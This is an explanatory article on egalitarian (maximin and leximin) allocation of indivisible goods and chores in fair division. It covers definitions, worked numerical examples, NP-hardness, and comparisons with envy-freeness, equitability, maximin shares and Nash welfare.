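# Egalitarian allocation of indivisible goods and chores

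## The allocation problem and the terms it uses

Egalitarian allocation is a problem in fair division, a field of economics and computer science that studies how to divide things among agents with different preferences. The problem is to assign each object in a set to a single agent, without splitting any object, so that the worst-off agent is as well off as possible. In the general version, one agent may want an object that another would find a burden.

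Assigning duties at a military camp is an everyday example of the allocation problem. *Efficient Almost-Egalitarian Allocation of Goods and Bads* (Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi, 2023) gives the example of night patrol, which most people consider a chore but a soldier who likes to see the sunrise may be glad to have. Other duties are unpleasant for everybody, and a few privileges, such as a weekend pass, please everybody. An officer who tries to make the worst-off soldier as well off as possible is looking for an egalitarian allocation.

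### Agents, objects and values

Let there be n agents and m objects. Each agent i places a value on each object o, a number u(i, o) that may be positive, zero or negative. If it is positive, o is a good for i; if it is negative, o is a chore for i; if it is zero, o is neutral for i. These words describe an object from one agent's point of view, so the patrol can be a chore for nine soldiers and a good for the tenth. An object that every agent values negatively is a universal chore, and a problem in which both positive and negative values occur is a mixed instance. (Conventions differ at zero. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Fair Division*, a survey of the field, count an object of value zero as a good and a chore at once. Little hangs on this.)

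Agents receive bundles of objects, and the usual assumption is that valuations are additive. A bundle S is then worth to agent i the sum of its parts:

u(i, S) = the sum of u(i, o) over all objects o in S

The empty bundle is worth zero. Additive values cannot represent a left shoe that is useless without the right one, or a second night patrol that is much worse than the first. But they require each agent to report only m numbers, rather than a separate value for each of the 2^m possible bundles. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) defends additive values on this practical ground, citing the websites Spliddit and Adjusted Winner, where tens of thousands of visitors have spread 100 points over the items they had to divide. Agents' values also need a common scale, because the egalitarian objective compares one agent's total with another's.

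### Every object goes to someone

An allocation A splits the m objects into n bundles A_1, ..., A_n, one for each agent, with every object in exactly one bundle. A bundle may be empty. Liu and colleagues call such an allocation complete, and call an allocation partial if it leaves some objects unassigned.

Requiring every item to be allocated hardly matters when all the items are goods, because any leftover good can go to an arbitrary player without lowering anyone's total. *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (Boehmer and Huang, 2026), which studies only goods, therefore loses nothing by letting each item go to "at most one player".

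The rule that every object must be allocated matters for chores. If agents could leave objects unallocated, the best choice with ten chores would be to leave out all ten, because everyone would score zero and nobody could score more. There would be no problem left to solve. In a mixed instance, the universal chores would be left out in the same way. An object that at least one agent values at zero or above doesn't cause this problem, because that agent can take it without loss. The rule therefore makes a difference only for universal chores, where it matches the situations people have in mind, such as when someone must work an unpopular shift or take over the debts of a dissolved partnership. Bogomolnaia and colleagues include this rule in their definition of a bad as a "non disposable" item.

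### The egalitarian value

For a given allocation, look at the agent with the smallest total. The egalitarian value E is the largest that this smallest total can be:

E = max over allocations A of ( min over agents i of u(i, A_i) )

An allocation that attains E is an egalitarian allocation. There may be several, since E depends only on the smallest total. The leximin rule breaks these ties by maximizing the second-smallest total, then the third-smallest, and so on. E can be positive, zero or negative. If most of the objects are chores, even an egalitarian allocation may leave the worst-off agent with a negative total.

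### Ana and Ben

A small instance will serve throughout. Ana and Ben have to divide four objects, p, q, r and s, which they value as follows.

| | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | −6 | −2 |

Ana and Ben both want p and q. Object r is a universal chore, worse for Ben than for Ana. Ana would quite like s, but Ben would rather not have it. At a camp, r might be cleaning the latrines and s the night patrol.

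Each object can go to either of two people, so there are 2^4 = 16 allocations. Ten of them leave somebody at zero or below. These are the other six:

| Ana takes | Ben takes | Ana's total | Ben's total | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, r, s | q | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| p, r | q, s | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| q, r, s | p | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| p, s | q, r | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| q, r | p, s | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| s | p, q, r | 1 | 7 | 1 |

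The egalitarian value is 5, and the only allocation that attains it gives p, r and s to Ana and q to Ben. To confirm this without the list, suppose both totals could exceed 5. Ben's total exceeds 5 only if he holds p, q or both, perhaps with one of the chores. If he holds both, Ana gets at most 1. If he holds only p, Ana has q, r and s, worth 2. If he holds only q, Ana has p, r and s, worth 5.

In this instance, the rule against leftovers also lowers the smaller total from 7 to 5. If Ana and Ben could throw r away, Ana would take p and s for 9, and Ben would take q for 7. If r had to be allocated and both valued it at −20, the best allocation would give Ana all four objects for a total of −6 and leave Ben with nothing, at zero. Every other allocation would leave someone below −6. For example, Ben would be at −7 if he received p, q and r.

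### Hard problems and approximate answers

Sixteen allocations are easy to check, but n agents and m objects have n^m possible allocations, which is 10^40 for ten agents and forty objects. The practical question is whether some method can avoid checking them all. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size. Here the input is the table of values, whose size grows with the number of agents, objects and digits in the values. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as the working definition of "fast enough". This definition is rough, but it separates methods that scale from methods that essentially try every possibility.

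NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to verify given a solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. No NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP is also quick to solve.

Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi note that finding an egalitarian allocation is NP-hard even for two agents, because it contains Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The reduction creates one object for each number, and both agents value the object at that number. An equal split exists exactly when the egalitarian value is half the sum of the list, so a fast method for computing egalitarian values would also solve Partition quickly, and Partition is NP-hard. The two agents have identical valuations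 and there are no chores, so the difficulty comes from indivisibility, not from mixing goods with chores.

When finding the best allocation is NP-hard, one can settle for an allocation that is provably close to the best. There are two common ways to measure how close it is.

A ratio guarantee bounds the quotient of the optimum and the algorithm's result. *Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines* (Schieber, Shachnai and Tamir, 2026) defines an r-approximation algorithm for a maximisation problem as one for which the optimum divided by the result is at most r on every instance. For Ana and Ben, a 2-approximation must bring the smaller total to at least 2.5, and only the first two allocations in the list above do that. The definition requires that dividing by the result makes sense. *Settling the Computational Complexity of Max-Min Allocation with Ternary Valuations* (Vu, Nguyen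 and colleagues, 2026) restricts its version to problems whose optimum is not negative.

Under an additive guarantee, the smallest total is at least E − δ for some stated amount δ, whatever the sign of E. A natural choice of δ is the value of one object, so that each agent gets at least E minus the largest absolute value that the agent places on any single object. This guarantee is weak with four objects. Ana's largest value is 8, so a result that leaves her at 5 − 8 = −3 would satisfy it. The guarantee becomes strong when there are hundreds of objects and the value of each is small relative to an agent's total.

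Besides fairness, one usually wants an allocation that wastes nothing. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no other allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off. The second line of the list is not Pareto-optimal. Ana gets 4 from p and r, and Ben gets 5 from q and s, but if Ben passes s to Ana, she gets 5 and he gets 7. This kind of waste is easy to spot when agents disagree about whether an object is a good or a chore, since an object held by someone who dislikes it should move to someone who likes it.

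*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) stresses, though, that Pareto-optimality is a very weak standard of fairness. If Ana gets p, q and s, for a total of 14, and Ben gets only the chore r, at −6, the allocation is Pareto-optimal because any other would lower Ana's total. Pareto-optimality does not compare Ana's points with Ben's, so it does not rule out this gap.

### Where the problem came from

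Writers on the subject usually connect the objective with the philosopher John Rawls. Vu and colleagues call it the "natural computational counterpart of the Rawlsian maximin principle". Rawls's difference principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains at length, requires that social and economic inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The allocation problem resembles this principle mostly in form. Rawls was choosing among economic systems for a whole society, and the principle does not cover who should do a particular chore. His least advantaged were an income class, identified by their share of things like income and wealth rather than by how much they enjoyed what they had.

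Maximin as a criterion of equity can also be confused with the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, under which a single decision-maker picks the option with the best worst case. Rawls (1974) tried to prevent this confusion in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. The allocation problem uses the equity criterion. All its values are known, and the minimum is taken over people rather than possible outcomes.

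The algorithms also come from work on machine scheduling. A factory must assign jobs to several machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible, and each job takes a known time on each machine. If every processing time is written as a negative value, the busiest machine is the worst-off agent, so this is egalitarian allocation with only universal chores. According to Schieber and colleagues, Horowitz and Sahni studied the problem first, with a method whose running time grows very quickly with the number of machines. In 1990, Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos gave the first polynomial-time approximation for any number of machines.

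The version with only goods is called the Santa Claus problem, after a 2006 paper by Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko. Santa has presents to distribute and wants the least happy child to be as happy as possible. The name now refers to two different problems. Schieber and colleagues use it for the general case, in which each child may value each present at any amount. Boehmer and Huang use it only for a narrower case, in which each present has a fixed value and each child values it at either that amount or zero.

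Bogomolnaia and colleagues believed their 2017 paper to be the first on a "mixed manna", a stock of items that some agents may like and others dislike. They allowed the items to be cut into shares. In *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores*, Aziz, Caragiannis and colleagues (2018) studied whole objects and used a different standard of fairness, under which any envy one agent has of another must disappear when some single object is removed from either of their bundles. Letting agents take turns picking their favourite remaining object meets this standard when all objects are goods and when all are chores, but it can fail when the two are mixed. For example, if two agents share one good worth 2 and three chores worth −3 each, the first to pick gets the good and one chore, for a total of −1, and the other gets two chores, for a total of −6. The second agent envies the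 first, and removing any one object does not change that.

Work on the egalitarian objective itself for mixtures of goods and chores followed in 2023. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi gave a polynomial-time algorithm with an additive guarantee of one object. They simplified a technique that Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos devised for machine scheduling and that Bezáková and Dani later adapted to goods. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) presented an efficient algorithm for exact leximin allocations when each object adds −1, 0 or one fixed positive amount to a bundle. In October 2026, Vu and colleagues extended the exact results to additive values of −2, 0 and any fixed positive whole number.

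## What maximising the minimum asks for, and how it differs from other standards of fairness

An officer has to compare Ana's 5 points with Ben's 7 to decide who is worst off. Several other standards of fairness avoid that comparison, and much of the debate over the egalitarian objective is about whether making it is justified.

### What the numbers have to mean

Comparing agents' scores requires a common scale, on which one point means as much to Ana as to Ben, and also a common zero. An agent who receives nothing scores zero, so any two such agents count as equally well off under this objective, whatever they had before the division.

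Changing the level from which an agent's utility is measured can change which allocation is optimal. Suppose Ben starts 10 points ahead, perhaps because he had the weekend pass last month, and the officer adds those points to each of his totals. The old optimum, which gives p, r and s to Ana and q to Ben, now scores 5 for Ana and 17 for Ben. Giving Ana all four objects scores 10 for each, and no other allocation raises the smaller total above 9. Endriss suggests that when agents start at very different levels, it may be more meaningful to look at their relative gains and losses than at their absolute utilities. The standard version of the problem avoids this issue by counting only the objects being allocated.

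The table below compares three ways of scoring an allocation: the sum of the agents' totals, the smallest total, and the product of the totals, which economists call Nash welfare. For each, it shows whether changing the numbers can change which of two allocations scores higher.

| Change | Sum | Minimum | Product (positive totals only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one agent's totals by 3 | can alter the ranking | can alter it | no effect |
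| Add 10 to one agent's totals | no effect | can alter it | can alter it |
| Multiply everyone's totals by 3 | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Add 10 to everyone's totals | no effect | no effect | can alter it |

Only the minimum is sensitive to both kinds of change in a single agent's numbers, so it places the strictest requirements on those numbers. Economists express such requirements as invariance conditions. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) uses one that goes back to Amartya Sen: a social ranking must stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number and a separate constant is added to each person's. Under this condition, a planner may compare how much two people gain but not how well off they are. The sum satisfies the condition, but the minimum does not, as Ben's head start shows.

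Comparing levels as well as gains is a stronger assumption. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), on sharing out cuts in electricity generation, considers it hard to justify for households unless someone has calibrated in detail what energy is worth to each customer. But it also cites a classical result by Sen and others that, without any comparisons between people, no continuous welfare function can satisfy a short list of standard conditions for every possible set of utilities.

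### Nominal and normalised values

Suppose Cara and Dan must divide four goods. Cara values each at 1 and Dan values each at 3. If these values are not rescaled, maximising the minimum gives three goods to Cara and one to Dan, so that both score 3. With an even split, Cara would score 2 and Dan would score 6.

That is reasonable if Dan does enjoy each good three times as much, since one good then benefits him as much as three benefit Cara. It is much less reasonable if he just tends to report larger numbers. Dividing each agent's values by the agent's total for all the objects guards against this. Cara's total is 4 and Dan's is 12, so every good becomes worth a quarter to each of them, and the best allocation gives them two goods apiece, for a score of one half each. The undivided numbers are called nominal values and the divided ones normalised values. Websites that give every visitor 100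 points to spread over the items collect values that are already normalised.

Normalising also removes one incentive to lie. Under nominal values, Dan could get two goods instead of one by reporting 1 for each good instead of 3. Both reports give the same normalised values, so this particular lie would no longer affect the allocation.

But in a mixed instance the total by which one divides may be zero or negative. For all four of their objects, Ana's total is 10 and Ben's is 5, which causes no trouble. Now let Ben dislike r more and more, with the other values fixed:

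| Ben's value for r | Ben's total | q after division | r after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 5 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| −10.9 | 0.1 | 70 | −109 |
| −11 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| −12 | −1 | −7 | 12 |

In the second row, dividing by a small total makes Ben's values far larger than Ana's. In the last row, the total is negative and the signs flip, so cleaning the latrines becomes Ben's favourite object and q, which Ben wants most, becomes the worst of the four. Dividing by the absolute value of the total would restore the signs, and it works well enough when all objects are chores, but the values would still become very large when the total is near zero.

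In *Equitable Allocation for Mixtures of Goods and Chores*, Hosseini and Sethia (2025) call an instance normalised if all agents have the same total value for the whole set of objects, and type-normalised if they also have the same total for their goods and the same total for their chores. Most instances can't be rescaled to be type-normalised. If Ana's goods add up to 14 and her chores to −4, while Ben's add up to 13 and −8, no single factor makes both of Ben's totals match Ana's. Scaling goods and chores by different factors would distort how much of a good each agent would accept in return for a chore. One could instead divide each agent's values by the sum of their absolute values, which is 18 for Ana and 21 for Ben, and is positive for anyone who cares about at least one object. But that assumes everybody has an equal stake in the division, which needs its own defence. *The Good, the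 Bad and the Submodular* and Vu and colleagues take the values as given, as do the examples below unless they mention normalisation.

### Why the product of values breaks down

When there are only goods, maximising the product of people's utilities is the more popular objective, and for good reason. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change which allocation maximises the product. According to *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (2025), researchers have also used this objective to show that there is always a Pareto-optimal allocation in which any envy one person has of another could be eliminated by removing one object.

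With negative totals it goes badly wrong, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Aleksandrov and Walsh (2019), in *Greedy Algorithms for Fair Division of Mixed Manna*, give an example with two agents and three objects:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Second agent | −4 | 2 | 1 |

The largest product is 12. One way to reach it is to give b and c to the first agent, for a utility of −3, and a to the second, for a utility of −4. Each agent then holds the object that only the other one wants. If they swapped a and b, their utilities would be 3 and 2, but the product would fall to 6. Judging by the minimum correctly favours the swap, which raises the minimum from −4 to 2.

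The product of utilities does not measure welfare when some agents have negative utility, because its response to further losses depends on whether the number of such agents is odd or even. With three, the product is negative and further losses to them lower it, as they should, but with two, further losses raise it. Considering only allocations in which nobody has negative utility does not always solve the problem, because no such allocation exists when the universal chores are heavy enough.

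For chores alone, one could drop the minus signs and use the product of the agents' burdens. Aleksandrov and Walsh show that both minimising and maximising this product can go wrong. With two agents, minimising it favours giving every chore to one of them, because the other's burden is then zero and so is the product. Even if each agent must take at least one of four identical chores, a split of three and one has a product of 3, lower than the 4 of an even split. Maximising the product does better with identical chores but can go wrong with different ones. Suppose one agent values three chores at −2, −1 and −4, and another values them at −1, −2 and −4. The largest product is 12, which can come from burdens of 4 and 3 or from burdens of 6 and 2. The second case arises when each agent gets the small chore they dislike more and the first agent also gets the big chore. The products are equal,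 but the first allocation has the higher minimum utility, −4 rather than −6.

When all the objects are goods, maximising the product guarantees that removing one object would eliminate any envy. *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Barman, HV and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no welfare function guarantees this for chores. Maximising the minimum doesn't either, but the minimum measures how the worst-off person fares whether totals are positive or negative. If it rises from −7 to −5, the lowest total has improved by 2.

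### Wasted value, and the leximin repair

The egalitarian value depends only on the lowest score, so an allocation can attain the best possible value and still be wasteful. For example, if a single object is worth 0 to Cara and 5 to Dan, Cara scores 0 whoever gets it. The egalitarian value is therefore 0 under both allocations, even though giving the object to Cara loses the 5 points Dan would have gained.

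Mixed instances make this worse, because one agent who dislikes everything keeps the minimum at zero or below. Suppose that Eva values each of ten objects at −1 and that Cara and Dan value each at 1. Eva should clearly get nothing. The minimum is then 0 whether Cara and Dan take five objects each or Cara takes all ten, so the plain egalitarian objective ranks the two allocations equally.

The leximin rule maximises the smallest total, then the second-smallest, then the third, which settles both cases. In the first, it chooses the sorted totals (0, 5) over (0, 0), so Dan gets the object. In the second, it chooses (0, 5, 5) over (0, 0, 10), so the objects are split evenly.

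A leximin allocation is always Pareto-optimal. If another allocation made one agent better off and none worse off, its sorted list of totals would be larger at the first place where the two lists differ, so the original allocation would not be leximin. Endriss notes that leximin also satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which a change that narrows the gap between two agents without altering their combined total never makes things worse. Several allocations can be leximin, but they all produce the same sorted list of totals.

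Leximin first maximises the smallest total, and its later steps cannot change that result. It therefore raises the smallest total by one point even when this lowers everyone else's total by a hundred.

### Four other standards on one example

Fair-division researchers also use several other standards, most of which began as exact requirements that can be impossible to meet when objects are indivisible. If two agents both want the only good, one will envy the other and their totals will be unequal. Researchers usually relax these requirements by allowing an error of one object.

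Change one number in Cara and Dan's instance, so that the first good is worthless to Cara:

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An egalitarian allocation gives x, y and z to Cara and w to Dan, so each scores 3. It is the only egalitarian allocation, because Cara cannot score more than 3 and needs all three of those goods to score 3. A second allocation, for comparison, gives Cara x and y, for a score of 2, and Dan w and z, for a score of 6.

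An allocation is **envy-free** if every agent values their own bundle at least as highly as anyone else's. Envy-freeness up to one object, the standard that Aziz and colleagues applied to mixed instances, allows envy if removing one object from either bundle would end it. The egalitarian allocation fails this weaker standard because Dan has one good and Cara has three. To Dan, Cara's bundle is worth 9, or 6 with one good removed, while Dan's own is worth 3. The second allocation is envy-free.

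Proportionality requires that each of n agents receive at least 1/n of the total value they assign to all the objects. Proportionality up to one object, as Liu and colleagues define it for mixed instances, lets an agent reach that share after adding one object from someone else's bundle or dropping one from their own. Dan's share is 6, half of the total of 12. The egalitarian allocation gives Dan 3, and one more good would bring Dan to 6, so it is proportional up to one object, as is the second allocation. Any allocation that is envy-free up to one object is also proportional up to one object. The reverse doesn't hold, because the egalitarian allocation isn't envy-free up to one object for Dan.

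**Equitability** requires all agents to have the same total, each measured by their own values. An allocation is equitable up to one object if, whenever one agent has less than another, removing one good from the richer bundle or one chore from the poorer one would close the gap. The egalitarian allocation is exactly equitable because both agents get 3. The second allocation is not equitable even up to one object, because Cara has 2 and Dan has 6, and removing one good would still leave Dan with 3.

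**The maximin share.** Suppose Dan must sort the objects into two bundles and will receive the worse one. Dan's maximin share is the most Dan can secure this way, which is 6, with two goods in each bundle. Cara's is 1. An allocation meets the standard if every agent gets at least their maximin share. The second allocation does, but the egalitarian one does not, because it leaves Dan at 3.

| | Cara x, y, z; Dan w | Cara x, y; Dan w, z |
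|---|---|---|
| Totals | 3 and 3 | 2 and 6 |
| Envy-free up to one object | no | yes |
| Proportional up to one object | yes | yes |
| Equitable up to one object | yes | no |
| Everyone has their maximin share | no | yes |

This pattern arises because envy-freeness, proportional shares and maximin shares each use one agent's values at a time, whereas maximising the minimum compares values across agents. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* that multiplying one agent's values by a constant doesn't affect whether an allocation is envy-free, but can upset equitability. Such scaling also doesn't affect whether an allocation gives each agent their proportional or maximin share. If Dan had written 1 instead of 3 throughout, the same allocations would have been envy-free, but the egalitarian allocation would have been different.

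Ana and Ben's instance doesn't distinguish between the standards. Ana gets p, r and s, which she values at 5, the same as she values q. Ben gets q, which he values at 7, and he values Ana's bundle at −2. Neither envies the other, and each has at least half of their own total and at least their maximin share, which is 5 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Ben has 2 points more than Ana, and removing q from his bundle would eliminate that gap.

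Since Cara and Dan's disagreement seems to come from the scales, one might hope that normalising would end it. For two agents who divide goods, it does: a leximin allocation of normalised values is always envy-free up to one object. Three agents are enough to break this. Each of the following has a total of 30:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
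| Second agent | 28 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third agent | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The first agent must have object 1, or the minimum is zero. The second agent values objects 2 and 3 at 1 each. Leximin gives both to the second agent and object 4 to the third, for totals of 30, 2 and 2. The third agent values the second agent's bundle at 20, or at 10 with one object removed, and its own at 2.

The same instance shows how a threshold differs from an optimum. The maximin shares are 0, 1 and 10. Moving object 3 to the third agent meets them, with totals of 30, 1 and 12, but lowers the smallest total from 2 to 1. The maximin share standard requires only that each agent reach its own threshold, whereas the egalitarian objective is to make the smallest total as large as possible. When all agents have the same valuation, the threshold equals the optimum, because an agent's maximin share is the egalitarian value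 among identical copies of that agent.

A threshold such as the maximin share can also be impossible to meet for every agent at once. Two agents can always both get their maximin share if one divides the items and the other chooses, but this guarantee doesn't extend to three. Feige, Sapir and Tauber constructed an instance with three agents and nine goods in which every agent's maximin share is 40, yet every allocation gives some agent 39 or less. In instances that mix goods and chores, even computing the shares is hard.

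### Where equitability has no solution

Equitability looks closest to the egalitarian objective because both compare totals between agents, but the two can require different allocations once agents disagree about which objects are chores.

If each object is a good for everybody or a chore for everybody, Hosseini and Sethia show that an allocation that is equitable up to one object always exists and is easy to find. In such an allocation, whenever one agent has a higher total value than another, removing a single object from one of their bundles eliminates that advantage. Their method allocates the goods first, each time letting the poorest agent take their favourite remaining good, and then the chores, each time giving the richest agent the remaining chore they dislike most.

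Objects that some agents like and others dislike can leave no such move available. Hosseini and Sethia's smallest example has two objects, which Alice values at −1 each and Bob at 1 each. There are three cases:

| Alice's objects | Alice's total | Bob's total | After the most helpful removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | Alice 0, Bob 1 |
| one | −1 | 1 | Alice 0, Bob 1, or Alice −1, Bob 0 |
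| both | −2 | 0 | Alice −1, Bob 0 |

Alice is worse off than Bob in every row, so no allocation is equitable up to one object. The egalitarian allocation gives both objects to Bob. Alice then gets 0, the most she can get, and Bob gets 2.

Deciding whether a mixed instance has an allocation that is equitable up to one object is NP-complete. Hosseini and Sethia prove this by a reduction from Partition, where the numbers to be split add up to 2T. The reduction creates one object for each number, four extra objects and four agents. The first two agents value each number-object at its number and each extra object at −3T. The last two value each number-object at 0 and each extra object at T.

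If the numbers split evenly, the first two agents can have T each and the last two can take two extra objects each, worth 2T. Removing one extra object from either of the larger bundles leaves T, so the allocation passes. Conversely, suppose some allocation passes. Checking the ways to hand out the extra objects shows that either the last two agents hold two each or every agent holds exactly one. In both cases, the first two agents must each hold number-objects worth at least T for the allocation to pass. The numbers add up to 2T, so they split evenly.

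Normalising helps more with equitability than it did with envy. If all agents have the same total and all values are −1, 0 or 1, an allocation that is equitable up to one object always exists, and Hosseini and Sethia find it in polynomial time. But the leximin allocation can fail this standard, even in a normalised instance. In their example, one agent values two objects at 10 and −15, and the other values them at −2 and −3, so both totals are −5. Maximising the minimum gives the first object to the first agent and the second to the second, for 10 and −3, and removing one object doesn't close that gap. Giving the first agent both objects is equitable up to one object, since dropping the −15 would lift that agent to 10, but the totals are then −5 and 0, so the minimum falls from −3 to −5.

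An equitable allocation can also be purely wasteful. If Cara receives the object that only Dan wants, both score 0 and the allocation is perfectly equitable. Leximin and equitability conflict less when all goods have strictly positive value. Hosseini and colleagues report that leximin allocations then satisfy a stronger version of equitability, in which removing any good from the richer bundle eliminates its advantage, but that for chores leximin can violate even the weaker version.

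### What leximin delivers when values are −1, 0 or c

Most of the failures so far involve objects whose values differ in size. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* considers a simpler case, where every chore is worth −1 and every good is worth the same whole number c to whoever wants it, though agents may disagree about which objects are goods and which are chores. With additive valuations, every leximin allocation is then envy-free up to one object and proportional up to one object, and it gives all agents their maximin shares.

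To prove the result for envy, take a leximin allocation and two agents, i and j. First, i cannot value j's bundle more than j does. If i valued any object in it more than j does, the object would be either a chore for j that i doesn't mind or a neutral object for j that i wants. Moving it to i would then help one agent and hurt nobody.

Suppose i holds a chore. If j were more than one point ahead, moving the chore to j would raise i by 1, lower j by at most 1, and leave both above i's old total, which is impossible in a leximin allocation. So j is at most one point ahead, and dropping the chore ends any envy. Suppose instead that i holds no chores. If j has a good that i also wants, the same reasoning with a transfer of c points shows that j is at most c ahead, and removing that good ends any envy. If j has no such good, i values j's bundle at zero or less and so does not envy j.

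The argument works only if each transfer takes no more from the giver than it gives the receiver. Cara and Dan's goods don't meet this condition, because moving one from Cara to Dan takes 1 from Cara and gives Dan 3, while moving it back takes 3 from Dan and gives Cara 1.

In this class leximin allocations are also Lorenz dominating, meaning that for every k, the k smallest totals add up to at least as much as the k smallest totals in any other allocation. With k = 1 this is the egalitarian objective. With k = n it means that maximising the smallest total does not reduce the sum of all the totals, which is as large as possible. If some allocation gives every agent a total of at least zero, the leximin allocation also maximises the product of the totals.

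Some of these guarantees still hold when an object's value depends on what else is in the bundle. Under order-neutral submodular valuations, an object's marginal value never rises as the bundle grows, and the collection of marginal values doesn't depend on the order in which objects are added. Leximin allocations are then still Lorenz dominating and proportional up to one object, but they may not be envy-free up to one object or give each agent any positive fraction of its maximin share. In one instance, an agent ends up with a value of 2c − 1 and values the other agent's bundle at 3c, which is still 2c after one object is removed. In another, an agent with a maximin share of 1 gets 0.

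### The case for the objective and the case against it

The simplest argument for maximising the minimum is that an egalitarian allocation always exists, because there are finitely many allocations and one of them must have the largest minimum. Some instances have no allocation that is equitable up to one object, and some have none that gives every agent their maximin share. An allocation that is envy-free up to one object always exists, even in mixed instances, but in 2025 Barman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether three agents can always have one that is also Pareto-optimal. Leximin allocations are Pareto-optimal in every instance.

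Vu and colleagues stress that an egalitarian allocation gives a direct guarantee to the worst-off agent, which matters most when the objects are essential resources or heavy burdens. An officer can keep every soldier's utility at −10 or better exactly when the egalitarian value is at least −10, and an egalitarian allocation then does so. An envy-free allocation does not guarantee this, since the soldiers may all be equally miserable and have no wish to trade places.

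However, maximising the minimum requires comparing different people's values, which may not be comparable. If Dan's 3 and Cara's 1 only reflect different ways of filling in a form, the objective takes goods from Dan for no reason. This objection has no general answer, but it is much weaker when the values have a natural common unit, such as hours of work or money. In other settings one can normalise the values, though negative values cause difficulties. People do seem to compare values across people anyway. Hosseini and Sethia cite a series of studies with human subjects in which equitability, which also relies on such comparisons, had a major effect on how fair an allocation seemed.

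A harder objection is that leximin can take a lot from one agent to give a worse-off agent a little. In the three-agent instance above, leximin chooses 30, 2 and 2 over 30, 1 and 12, so the third agent loses ten points and the second gains one. If all of the third agent's values are multiplied by a hundred, leximin makes the same choice and the third agent loses a thousand. A defender can reply that this is what priority for the worst off means, and that anyone who would trade it away at some rate should maximise a different function. That reply is consistent, but it will not persuade somebody who finds the trade absurd. A better reply is that the conflict between maximising the minimum and maximising the sum depends on the instance. When all values are −1, 0 or c, the same allocation does both.

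Maximising the minimum can also leave envy. Dan has one good and would rather have Cara's three. On the nominal reading Dan has no complaint, because the two are equally well off. On the other reading, Dan loses out because of how the valuations are scaled. No rule can satisfy both readings in general, as Hosseini and colleagues show with an example that works for three or more agents. With three agents there are six goods. Two of the agents value the first good at 1 and the others at 0.01 each, and the third agent values all six at 0.175 each, so everyone's total is 1.05. One of the first two agents must go without the first good and can get at most 0.05. Equitability up to one object then allows the third agent only one good, because with two, removing one would still leave 0.175. That leaves five goods for the first two agents, so one of them gets at least three, and the third agent envies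 that bundle even after one good is removed. Leximin satisfies equitability up to one object here and gives the third agent one good.

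## How hard the problem is with only goods or only chores

No known fast method always finds an optimal egalitarian allocation when the items are all goods or all chores. The two cases differ sharply in how close to the optimum a fast method can come.

### Two agents with identical values

A reduction from Partition shows that the problem is NP-hard even for two agents with identical values. For example, goods worth 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 add up to 26, and the egalitarian value is 13, because 5 + 8 = 3 + 4 + 6. Goods worth 2, 4, 6 and 10 add up to 22, but even numbers cannot add up to 11. The best split is 10 against 12, so the egalitarian value is 10 and the answer to the Partition question is no.

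For chores, each number becomes negative. With the first list, both agents can get −13 or better, but only through an even split. With the second list, the best split gives one agent −12 and the other −10, so the worse-off agent falls short of −11. With two identical agents, the same splits are optimal for goods and for chores, because making the smaller pile as large as possible also makes the larger pile as small as possible.

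### Exact answers for small instances

Partition is hard only when the numbers are long. If they are short and there are few agents, dynamic programming quickly finds the exact optimum. The method takes the objects one at a time and keeps a list of the totals the agents could have so far. Dividing p and q between Ana and Ben gives the pairs (13, 0), (8, 7), (5, 6) and (0, 13), with Ana's total first. The method drops (5, 6) because (8, 7) is better for both agents and any division of the remaining objects adds the same amounts to either pair. Adding r and dropping pairs that are no better for anyone leaves (13, −6), (9, 0), (8, 1), (4, 7) and (−4, 13). Assigning s to either Ana or Ben turns these five pairs into ten, and the best is (5, 7).

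Dynamic programming saves much more work when there are many goods. Suppose two agents share 100 goods, each worth a whole number up to 1,000 to each agent. Neither agent's total can exceed 100,000, so the algorithm only needs a table that stores, for each possible total of the first agent, the best total the second could have. The table has about 100,000 rows, whereas there are 2^100 (roughly 10^30) allocations. But if the values had twenty digits, the table could need 10^22 rows, although the input would be only about 4,000 digits long. This is why dynamic programming doesn't contradict NP-hardness. Each extra agent also adds a dimension to the table.

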